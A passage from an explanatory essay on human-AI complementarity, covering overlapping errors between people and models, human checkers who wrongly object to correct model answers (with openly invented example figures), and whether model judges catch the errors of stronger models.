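When people work with a model, they should probably answer before seeing its answer, since they correctly answered fewer of the questions it got wrong after seeing its suggestions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that before adopting a model, hospitals use their own cases to measure how much its errors overlap with clinicians' errors. Prompting a model to think differently from people may not be enough to reduce the overlap. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, and prompts designed to change this did not work reliably.

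### When people are more distractible than the model

The most accurate models resembled people less than some weaker models did on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems. If the same is true for problems with irrelevant details, people and models will agree less as models improve, because the models will ignore details that still distract people.

The checker would then mostly err by objecting to correct answers. For example, the people who answered $3.50 to the harder chips problem would have rejected a model's correct answer of $0.75 if they had trusted their own answer. Some might have seen their mistake when they compared the two answers, but Lawson and colleagues didn't test this.

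False objections can outnumber real ones even when the checker is fairly good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. A person catches 16 of the errors but also rejects 98 of the 980 correct answers. Only 16 of the 114 objections, or 14%, are justified. If the person's answer replaced the model's after every objection, the work would contain more errors than before.

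The few errors that remain may also be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass when the judges tend to miss the same errors. Strong models could therefore become less like people and make errors more similar to one another's. The evidence for the two trends comes from different models and tasks, and none of it comes from problems with added distractors.

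People may still be useful for other kinds of checking. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing signs of manipulation and everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats. The person who set a problem also knows what they wanted to ask, so they can say whether small kiwis should count, even if a model is better at checking the sum.
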